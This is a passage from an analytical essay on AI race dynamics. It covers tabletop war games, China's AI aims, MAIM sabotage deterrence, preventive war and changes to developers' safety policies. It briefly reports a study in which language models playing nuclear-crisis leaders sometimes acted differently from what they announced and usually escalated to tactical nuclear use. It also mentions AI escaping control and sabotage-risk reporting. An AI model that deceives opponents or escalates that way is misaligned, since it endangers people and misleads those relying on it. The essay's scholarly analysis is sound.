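In the 2025 experiment, which involved 398 students, groups again competed more than individuals, whether or not the two sides had equal power. Players with more power than their opponents competed more than those with equal or less power. If countries behave the same way, an American lead could make Washington less cooperative. But these students decided alone, without talking to anyone, and the researchers created the groups just by telling students they belonged to one.

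Research on in-groups and out-groups is weaker evidence about rivalry between companies than between nations. Engineers move between American AI developers and keep their friends, so people at a rival company may be colleagues next year. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) warns that the idea of an AI race encourages people to think of nations as in-groups and out-groups, and that people devalue the out-groups they construct. The paper bases this link on existing psychology and doesn't test it.

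### Deceit in "Intelligence Rising"

Some researchers have used role-play to explore how a whole race might unfold. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country. In each two-year turn, a team chooses two political actions and decides how to spend its research effort. It can keep either secret. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, roughly equivalent to AGI, a roll of the dice decides whether the AI is safe.

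Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In most of them, teams publicly condemned underhand behaviour while privately engaging in it. For example, a company might sign a treaty against advancing the most capable systems before the safety research was complete, then keep advancing them in secret. Theft of models or algorithms was among the most common events. In quite a few games, a bloc that was about to lose attacked the leader.

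Companies spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, while often neglecting it themselves. Players agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly in only a few games. In those games, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with large research resources chose to cheat. The American companies deceived their government more often than the Chinese companies deceived theirs.

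In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team the option of delaying deployment because of safety concerns, but no team took it. Many of the players knew the dangers well, and in at least 10 games most players already worked on AI development or governance.

These results are suggestive at best. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They kept written records of only 17 of the 43 games and give few counts, so claims about "most games" rest largely on their memory. The rules also encourage bad behaviour. They allow secret actions, and asking players whether they want to break a treaty may give them the idea. Above all, players don't have to live with the consequences, so someone who deploys a dangerous AI near the end of a game may mostly want to see what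 happens.

### Does China want superintelligence?

In all these settings, what one side believes about the other can matter more than the truth. The most important belief in the American debate is that China is trying to build superintelligence first.

The belief goes back to 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. The belief has since spread to both parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China.

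China's public plans put little emphasis on building superintelligence. Its most comprehensive national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and is mainly about using AI throughout the economy, partly to cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 does mention general AI, but only as something whose "development paths" China will explore. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to electricity and the steam engine. The government also has not gathered the country's chips in one place, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require.

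The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money than their American rivals. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion by the time of its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world.

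The evidence best fits a Chinese government that wants useful AI and Chinese companies that would like to build AGI if they had the resources. China could have a secret AI programme, just as the United States kept the Manhattan Project out of its public documents in 1943, but such a programme would need a great many chips, and China is short of them.

Even so, China might not agree to stop. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) describes the United States as running sprints while China runs a marathon. He thinks Beijing takes many of the dangers of AI more seriously than Washington does, but doesn't see Americans' fear of their own systems as a reason to slow down. China could also change course quickly, because it already has companies only months behind the frontier and a government that can direct them.

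### Who benefits from the story

Rendall and colleagues quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In the headline of *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he attributes the race to American companies instead. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* similarly describes the actual race to AGI as mainly among American companies.

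His case rests partly on who gains from talk of a race. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that America must win the "AI War". Scale AI had received a $249 million deal from the Defense Department in 2022. Wang also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns about "Better dead than Red", in 2025. When California considered a law in 2024 that would have required safety tests for powerful models, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's plan for AI, and cited it in support of every policy the company wanted.

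The story of a race with China has also been used to justify opposite policies. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China so that America can win, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling them to China. Listeners should be suspicious of an argument that supports whatever its user already wants, but it could still be true.

Transformer's article doesn't independently support Ó hÉigeartaigh, because its author based much of it on a paper she wrote with him. Their evidence about American lobbying is strong, but the claim about Chinese intentions depends mostly on public documents and interviews with outside experts, which can't rule out that leaders in Beijing privately want something else.

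### A fear that no lead can satisfy

Qian attributes the story's persistence more to psychology than to lobbying. She calls it the "but China" bundle, a set of beliefs about Chinese advantages that people use to argue against regulation in the United States. Three of the beliefs are about inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and the others are about results, such as commercial success and the popularity of open-weight models. People move from one belief to another, so rebutting one doesn't settle the argument.

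She thinks the beliefs share a few errors. People mistake the Chinese government's ambitions for achievements, treat resources as capabilities, and generalise from a few striking examples. China's supposed advantage in data is an example of the second error. China has over a billion people online, but only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and the big Chinese platforms keep outside developers from collecting their data. Chinese developers therefore train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet data as American developers.

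Her argument raises a problem for those who want to build a lead first and slow down later. If Americans are anxious about losing, and not just about a measurable gap, a larger lead may not calm them. That would explain why nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Her evidence on this point comes from conversations and her reading of the debate, so it shows that the attitude exists but not how common it is.

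People who consider the threat real can accept much of this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, report that both Altman and Amodei think a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. This argument doesn't require China to be racing now. A one-party state that censors and closely watches its citizens could do great harm with a superintelligence even if it hadn't raced to build it. It would also be reasonable to guard against a small chance that Beijing is hiding its intentions.

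Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei gives too little argument for his fear of Chinese military domination. A country whose models lead in mathematics tests might still lag in drones, factories or cyber defence, and it might lose its lead within a month. Bauschard also points to a tension in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that China's AI will remain under the state's control. Amodei could reply that he mentions both dangers because he doesn't know which will occur. He would still need to explain how a better model would lead to a military victory.

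### The missile gap

Americans have overestimated a rival before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence analysts thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but some of his best evidence came from spy flights he did not want to reveal.

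Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviets had only a handful of missiles. Kennedy's government still expanded the Minuteman missile programme, which reached 1,000 missiles in 1967, and in October 1961 it announced publicly that the United States was far ahead. Many historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year. The false belief that the Soviets were ahead had helped create a real danger, which remained after the belief was corrected.

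In AI, as in the missile race, a rival announced grand ambitions, and people who stood to gain from alarm repeated them. Satellites could count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capability in the same way. Eisenhower could not show voters evidence of an American lead. Public tests do show one in AI, but the fear has persisted.

The missile gap does not by itself justify complacency either. The Soviet Union was a hostile dictatorship with a real missile programme, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Those who said in 1960 that the Soviets were behind were right, but they would have been wrong to conclude that the Soviets would stay behind.

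### What AI rivals have done to each other

Some hostile conduct between AI developers has led to criminal convictions. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google's self-driving car project and joined Uber, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret from Google. Trump pardoned him the next year. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, another former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. For the espionage charges, the jury had to find that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese state, but not that anyone in the Chinese government had asked him to do it.

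Other cases remain allegations. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had hired xAI's employees to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own models. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. In 2025 DeepSeek denied deliberately training its R1 model on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that its training data from the web might contain some.

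Anthropic supplied the figures in its accusation, and outsiders can't check the account records behind them. Whether copying a model's answers counts as theft is also a difficult legal question, since a customer who pays for an answer normally gets to keep it. But opening thousands of accounts under false names deceives the company that provides them, so if the accusation is true, the three companies acted badly even if the copying wasn't legally theft.

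No public evidence shows that one frontier developer has sabotaged another's training. The closest known case was internal: in 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of its models. Companies in ordinary industries also steal each other's secrets, and Levandowski took his files years before most executives thought superintelligence was near. The record shows that AI rivals sometimes behave badly, but it is much weaker evidence that a race to superintelligence makes them behave worse.

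Secrecy is more common than theft, and developers admit to it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, and gave competition as one of its reasons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China has told its leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Neither is bad conduct in itself, since a company that published everything would give its methods to the rivals who might steal them, and a government may reasonably protect its experts. But secrecy also hides how careful each developer is, so its rivals have to guess. A developer that underestimates a rival's caution will accept more danger to finish first.

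## Preventive attack and sabotage

A state that is losing the race can try to speed up its own development or stop the leader by force. Part of the argument's fourth premise is that racing raises the chance of war. It could do so most directly through a preventive attack, in which a state uses force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike and tries to strike first, as Israel said it was doing when it destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967. A government that bombed a data centre because the AI there might design better weapons in three years would be acting preventively, but it would be acting pre-emptively if it thought the AI was about to disable its missiles. Many lawyers accept pre-emption as self-defence but reject prevention. A fast intelligence explosion would make the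 two harder to tell apart, because harmless-looking research might produce a usable weapon within weeks.

### Why a rising power's promises fail

War is destructive, so two governments that could foresee its result would both be better off agreeing to that result without fighting. One reason they sometimes fail to, according to James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody will be able to hold it to that promise later.

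Suppose a leader and a follower are bargaining over influence worth 100 points, and each would lose 15 points by going to war, whoever wins. Today they are evenly matched, so each can expect 50 − 15 = 35 points from a war. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 60 for the leader and 40 for the follower. But once the leader has superintelligence, it will win a war nine times in ten and can expect 90 − 15 = 75 points from fighting. It will then refuse any deal that gives it less than 75, leaving the follower at most 25. The follower can expect 35 from attacking today, so it attacks, although both would have preferred the 60–40 split if the leader could have guaranteed it.

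More generally, let V be the value of what is at stake, p the follower's chance of winning a war today and q its chance later. If war would cost the two sides c₁ and c₂, the follower does better to attack now when

(p − q)V > c₁ + c₂.

The left side is what the follower loses as power shifts, and the right side is what the two sides together save by avoiding war. In the example, the follower's loss of 40 is greater than the joint saving of 30. If each side lost 100 by fighting, as it easily could in a nuclear war, the right side would be 200 and no shift in power would be large enough to justify an attack.

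Sabotage is harder to rule out, because it may not lead to war. Suppose a cyberattack on the leader's project has a 5% chance of starting that nuclear war, which lowers the follower's expected outcome by 5 points. If the cyberattack works, the two sides stay evenly matched and the follower gets 50 points. If it fails, the follower gets 25 at most. The follower then gains on average from any attack with more than a one-in-five chance of success. A government that would never start a war over AI might still attempt sabotage at those odds.

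The leader could try to make its promise not to overthrow foreign governments binding by building it into its AI. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate about artificial superintelligence (ASI), Delaney considers whether the United States could do this. Its models would have to refuse to help with such an overthrow, and they would also have to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. China would also need a way to check that the rule was in place and worked.

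Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states have private information about their strength and reasons to bluff. Rendall and colleagues think AI would make this worse, because the two sides may disagree about how it affects the balance of power. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. Both could then go to war expecting to win.

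### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could help keep the peace. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds, because a superintelligence would threaten their survival whether the state controlled it or lost control of it. A state that foresees this has a reason not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this situation, and they want governments to make it more stable.

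Rivals could respond by spying, then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. At each step, the other side has a chance to back down.

For MAIM to work, rivals must be able to see how far each other's projects have progressed. They also need a shared understanding of the red line, the activity that will provoke an attack. The projects must remain vulnerable to attack. A state whose project is sabotaged must also limit its retaliation, or the first cyberattack could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

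Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures for each of these. Inspectors, perhaps AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules, could make progress visible. Governments would spell out the escalation ladder in advance and put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also agree not to fortify the data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1972 treaty to limit their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think fortification would be slow anyway, since an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

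Keeping AI projects vulnerable to sabotage conflicts with protecting them from theft. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might not want AI companies to reach the top of the five-level security scale, because rivals would then find it harder to watch and disrupt them. But weak security would also make theft easier for criminals and for states that care little about safety. Theft by the main rival would at least narrow the gap between the two competitors, which would reduce the reason to attack.

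### Who could tell when a line had been crossed?

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis checks the MAIM scheme against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds its red lines the weakest part. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis thinks that would leave almost no time to respond, because the next step might be a decisive weapon. A state could also approach the line gradually. If AI does 60% of a company's research one year and 70% the next, neither figure is an obvious reason to attack.

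He also says the plan for inspections is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspectors, but without inspectors nobody can tell when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else its rival values, such as AI projects that aren't dangerous or assets unrelated to AI. That would look much more like blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist.

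Nuclear deterrence has a much clearer trigger than a threat to sabotage AI projects. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, and that the victim can see the missile coming and knows who fired it. But an AI project might be hidden, and even if it isn't, foreign analysts may misjudge what it can do.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections an intelligence explosion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. A vague threshold can clearly deter, but the comparison is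 only partly reassuring, because a blackout is obvious, while a training run that crosses the threshold may look much like the previous one, even to the company's own staff.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its project, since it loses the project either way. Even if sabotage works nine times in ten, a state that races still has a one-in-ten chance of winning, while a state that stops has none. Racing becomes the worse choice only if failure has some further downside, such as wasted money or a wider conflict, or if stopping brings a benefit, such as the rival stopping too.

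Abecassis doubts that sabotage would have a 90% success rate. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to one from before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotage each other's projects, which slows both sides without stopping either. If sabotage can only delay a project, a state that wants to stop it has to threaten broader punishment, which makes war more likely.

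Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to divert money and time from research to defence, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They expect the threat to push developers away from the riskiest methods, especially fully automated research, and they also make the stronger claim that it would stop any bid for dominance.

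The threat may not be believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that American dominance would be less bad than a nuclear war. Governments also regard training an AI model as legitimate business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage, and the threat will seem empty until that changes. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

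They also object to judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, since it relies on disabling a project early rather than retaliating for an attack. They argue that the saboteur doesn't need to be identifiable, because the fear of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who carries it out. But attribution matters a great deal to the victim. In the Perry World House collection, Mueller observes that a state can't credibly threaten to punish an attacker it can't name. It might also punish the wrong one. If Russia secretly damaged an American project during a crisis over Taiwan, Washington could easily blame China.

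Hendrycks and Khoja say that much of the criticism of MAIM is about the race itself, which would tempt states to attack each other even if nobody had invented MAIM. They think escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no steps to cooperate, and that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing from them. The best-known defenders of deterrence by sabotage therefore accept the argument's claim about war, at least if nobody manages the race.

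Other proposals would make an attack less attractive instead of threatening one. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the systems that AI depends on more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking them. This is almost the reverse of MAIM, which relies on projects staying easy to disable. It would protect a reckless developer just as well as a careful one. Abecassis would keep the threats but move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in huge data centres, which outsiders can see. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

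### When leaders might attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to AGI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as yes, if people believe in powerful AI (*Import AI 430*, 2025). He sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because officials who don't understand what AI may become can't prepare for it, but officials who do may be more willing to attack a rival that is building it.

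Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would launch a preventive attack. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and many leaders will dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they think a visible intelligence explosion could make governments more willing to attack. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, when the threat to its position was smaller than permanent domination by a rival.

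Delaney guesses that there is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these guesses give MAIM about a 25% chance of working as its supporters expect. They also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, so MAIM could fail by provoking a fight as well as by being ignored.

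### Three nuclear precedents

States have faced a similar choice when a rival was building nuclear weapons. In the first decade after 1945, some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a large arsenal. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, also proposed preventive nuclear strikes. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested that America should be willing to start a war to secure peace. The Truman administration disowned his speech. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had boasted that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether a duty to future generations might require such a war, but his government formally rejected the idea the following year. In the early 1960s American officials also considered crippling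 China's nuclear programme but did not do so, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

Five years later the Soviet Union threatened China. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on an island in the Ussuri River and killed about 30 of them. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Historians disagree about whether Moscow was seriously considering an attack or wanted Beijing to believe it was. China agreed to talks about the border, so the threat partly worked. But the Chinese leaders were frightened enough to leave Beijing in October and put their forces on alert, which the Soviets could have mistaken for preparations to attack. China kept its nuclear weapons and sought better relations with the United States.

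Israel went further in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran, so it could do little to retaliate. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq's efforts towards a bomb had been hesitant before the raid. Afterwards Saddam Hussein began a secret and much more determined programme. Defenders of the raid can reply that he still had no bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later.

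In these cases, the only state that attacked struck a country without nuclear weapons. Three well-known cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a direct American or Chinese strike on the other's AI projects is unlikely. The American example is particularly encouraging, because the United States held back even when the Soviet Union had no bomb. But Washington could expect to deter the Soviets once they had one. A government that thought a rival's superintelligence would make deterrence impossible would have more to lose by waiting. Osirak also suggests that an attack could turn a loosely organised set of companies into a secret state project, with even less outside scrutiny.

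### Taiwan

Because American developers depend on Taiwan's chips, China could slow them by blockading the island, without attacking the United States. The effect would be gradual, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running. China also buys chips from Taiwan, which gives it a reason to leave the factories alone. American export controls weaken that reason, since the fewer advanced chips China can buy, the less it loses if production stops. New chip factories in the United States could add to the danger for a time through another case of the commitment problem, because China's leverage will shrink as they grow and it may prefer to act before then.

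Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. It is hard to say by how much, because China claimed the island long before anyone made AI chips there and might go to war over it for other reasons.

A war over Taiwan could also lead to attacks on AI projects that neither side would risk in peacetime. Delaney thinks strikes on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish once it was already fighting China. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Governments at war evidently do treat data centres as targets, though there is no sign that Iran was trying to hold back superintelligence.

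### AI in a nuclear crisis

A race could also make a crisis harder to manage by pushing armed forces to adopt AI quickly. AI might help leaders by giving them better information and being less prone to fear or anger. But if it speeds up military operations, leaders will have less time to think, and tired officials overwhelmed by data may trust its advice too much. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would keep to such a rule. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a partly automated system for launching missiles if a first strike killed the country's leaders, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

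In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave in such a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of fictional nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes made an action more violent than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was accidental.

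At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, even when losing badly, though the models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, which is a problem for a strategy that relies on escalating threats. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. A government that expected its rival to have superintelligence by a certain date would also face a deadline.

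We can't infer from these results how likely a real nuclear war is. Payne tested only three models, whose developers have since released better ones, and had no human players in the same games for comparison. A model may treat a fictional war as a contest to win, and different instructions might have produced much more cautious play. The models also had no generals, allies or voters to restrain them. The simulations are more relevant to the use of AI as an adviser, since an official who asks a model for options in a crisis may not realise how rarely it would suggest giving way.

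## What competition has done to safety so far

The models and experiments show why rivals might trade safety for speed, but not whether AI developers do. The best evidence would be a case in which a company or government weakened a safeguard and named a competitor as the reason, and no other explanation fits better. Such cases are rare, partly because companies and governments usually have more than one reason for a decision.

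Stated reasons can also mislead. A company may blame a rival for a change it wanted anyway, or it may worry about a rival and give a technical reason instead. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security to some of its models. That same month it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic says in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that too few employees could carry out such a theft to affect the risk much. That may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether pressure to release a new model also played a part.

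### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The clearest case is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its best-known safety pledge. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required certain safeguards once a model reached a certain level of capability. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original statement that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

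Version 3.0 removed that commitment, and Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it weakened the pledge in anticipation of what rivals might do.

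In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It wrote that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible". A developer without rivals would have had the same trouble with the tests and with that level of security.

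The old policy may also have given Anthropic a reason not to admit how capable its models were. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had this incentive because reaching a threshold would have brought costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic was close to one threshold when it changed the policy. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Under the old policy, once a model reached this threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the promise to make such a case. Anthropic did, however, publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting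 for the model to reach the old threshold.

In an appendix to Version 3.0, Anthropic describes how its conduct would depend on its rivals, which helps to distinguish between these explanations. The last row of the table below follows from what the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It alone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
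| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | To match them, and to delay until it can |
| A rival has a better safeguard that costs no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard, meaning AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI itself. For such AI, Anthropic promises to delay if it is comfortably ahead but makes no such promise in a close race with a careless rival. The best team in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves much the same way, taking only as much care over safety as its lead allows. Anthropic is unlikely to be comfortably ahead, so its promise commits it to little, but by its own account the presence of close, careless rivals decides whether it would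 commit to a delay.

### How much the change weakened

Anthropic's change affects stronger safeguards that it had promised for later models. For example, protection against theft by most state hackers is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic did not remove any safeguard already in place, and it still commits to its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

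The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic has since moved from strict rules that it could relax if others were lax to weaker rules that it will tighten if others are careful or if it is well ahead.

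Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in an online discussion of his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said that his writing on such commitments had generally discussed escape clauses, and that he had hoped the commitments would lead to regulation rather than a voluntary pause. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims but was surprised to have seen so few specific examples. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that a newspaper report blaming competitive pressures "oversimplifies the situation" but didn't seem wrong.

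Williams and Freund were alarmed at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value its new reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. But they think a pause, because it required a sacrifice, would have been a believable signal that the company thought the danger was serious. A report that calls the risk unacceptable, published alongside the model, won't have the same effect.

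Competition had earlier helped to spread safety policies, too. Within months of Anthropic's first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and 11 companies had done so by early 2026. California, New York and the European Union then wrote parts of the idea into law. Anthropic had hoped for this and called it a "race to the top". The worry now is that companies that copied the original pledge will follow Anthropic in dropping it, but without adopting the new reports.

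### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this line at the time.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards in response to a rival, but OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It can then lower them only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, if it says publicly that it is doing so, and if its own safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. OpenAI says the last condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

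That condition would stop two companies that both adopted the clause from dragging each other down step by step, because neither could use it to weaken its safeguards below the other's. It gives less protection when a rival has no such rule. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's block 20%. OpenAI could then drop to 25% and still be the more protective of the two, provided it judged that the overall risk hardly changed.

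Someone who can get help with a weapon from a careless rival gains little from a second source, so OpenAI's strict safeguards against misuse might make little difference. But the chance that a rival's AI might escape is no reason for OpenAI to care less about losing control of its own, because a second escape would add to the danger. The clause applies to both kinds of risk, although the argument for it fits only misuse.

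The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to weaken its safeguards and wanted to limit how much. It permits the company to lower them but doesn't prove that it has.

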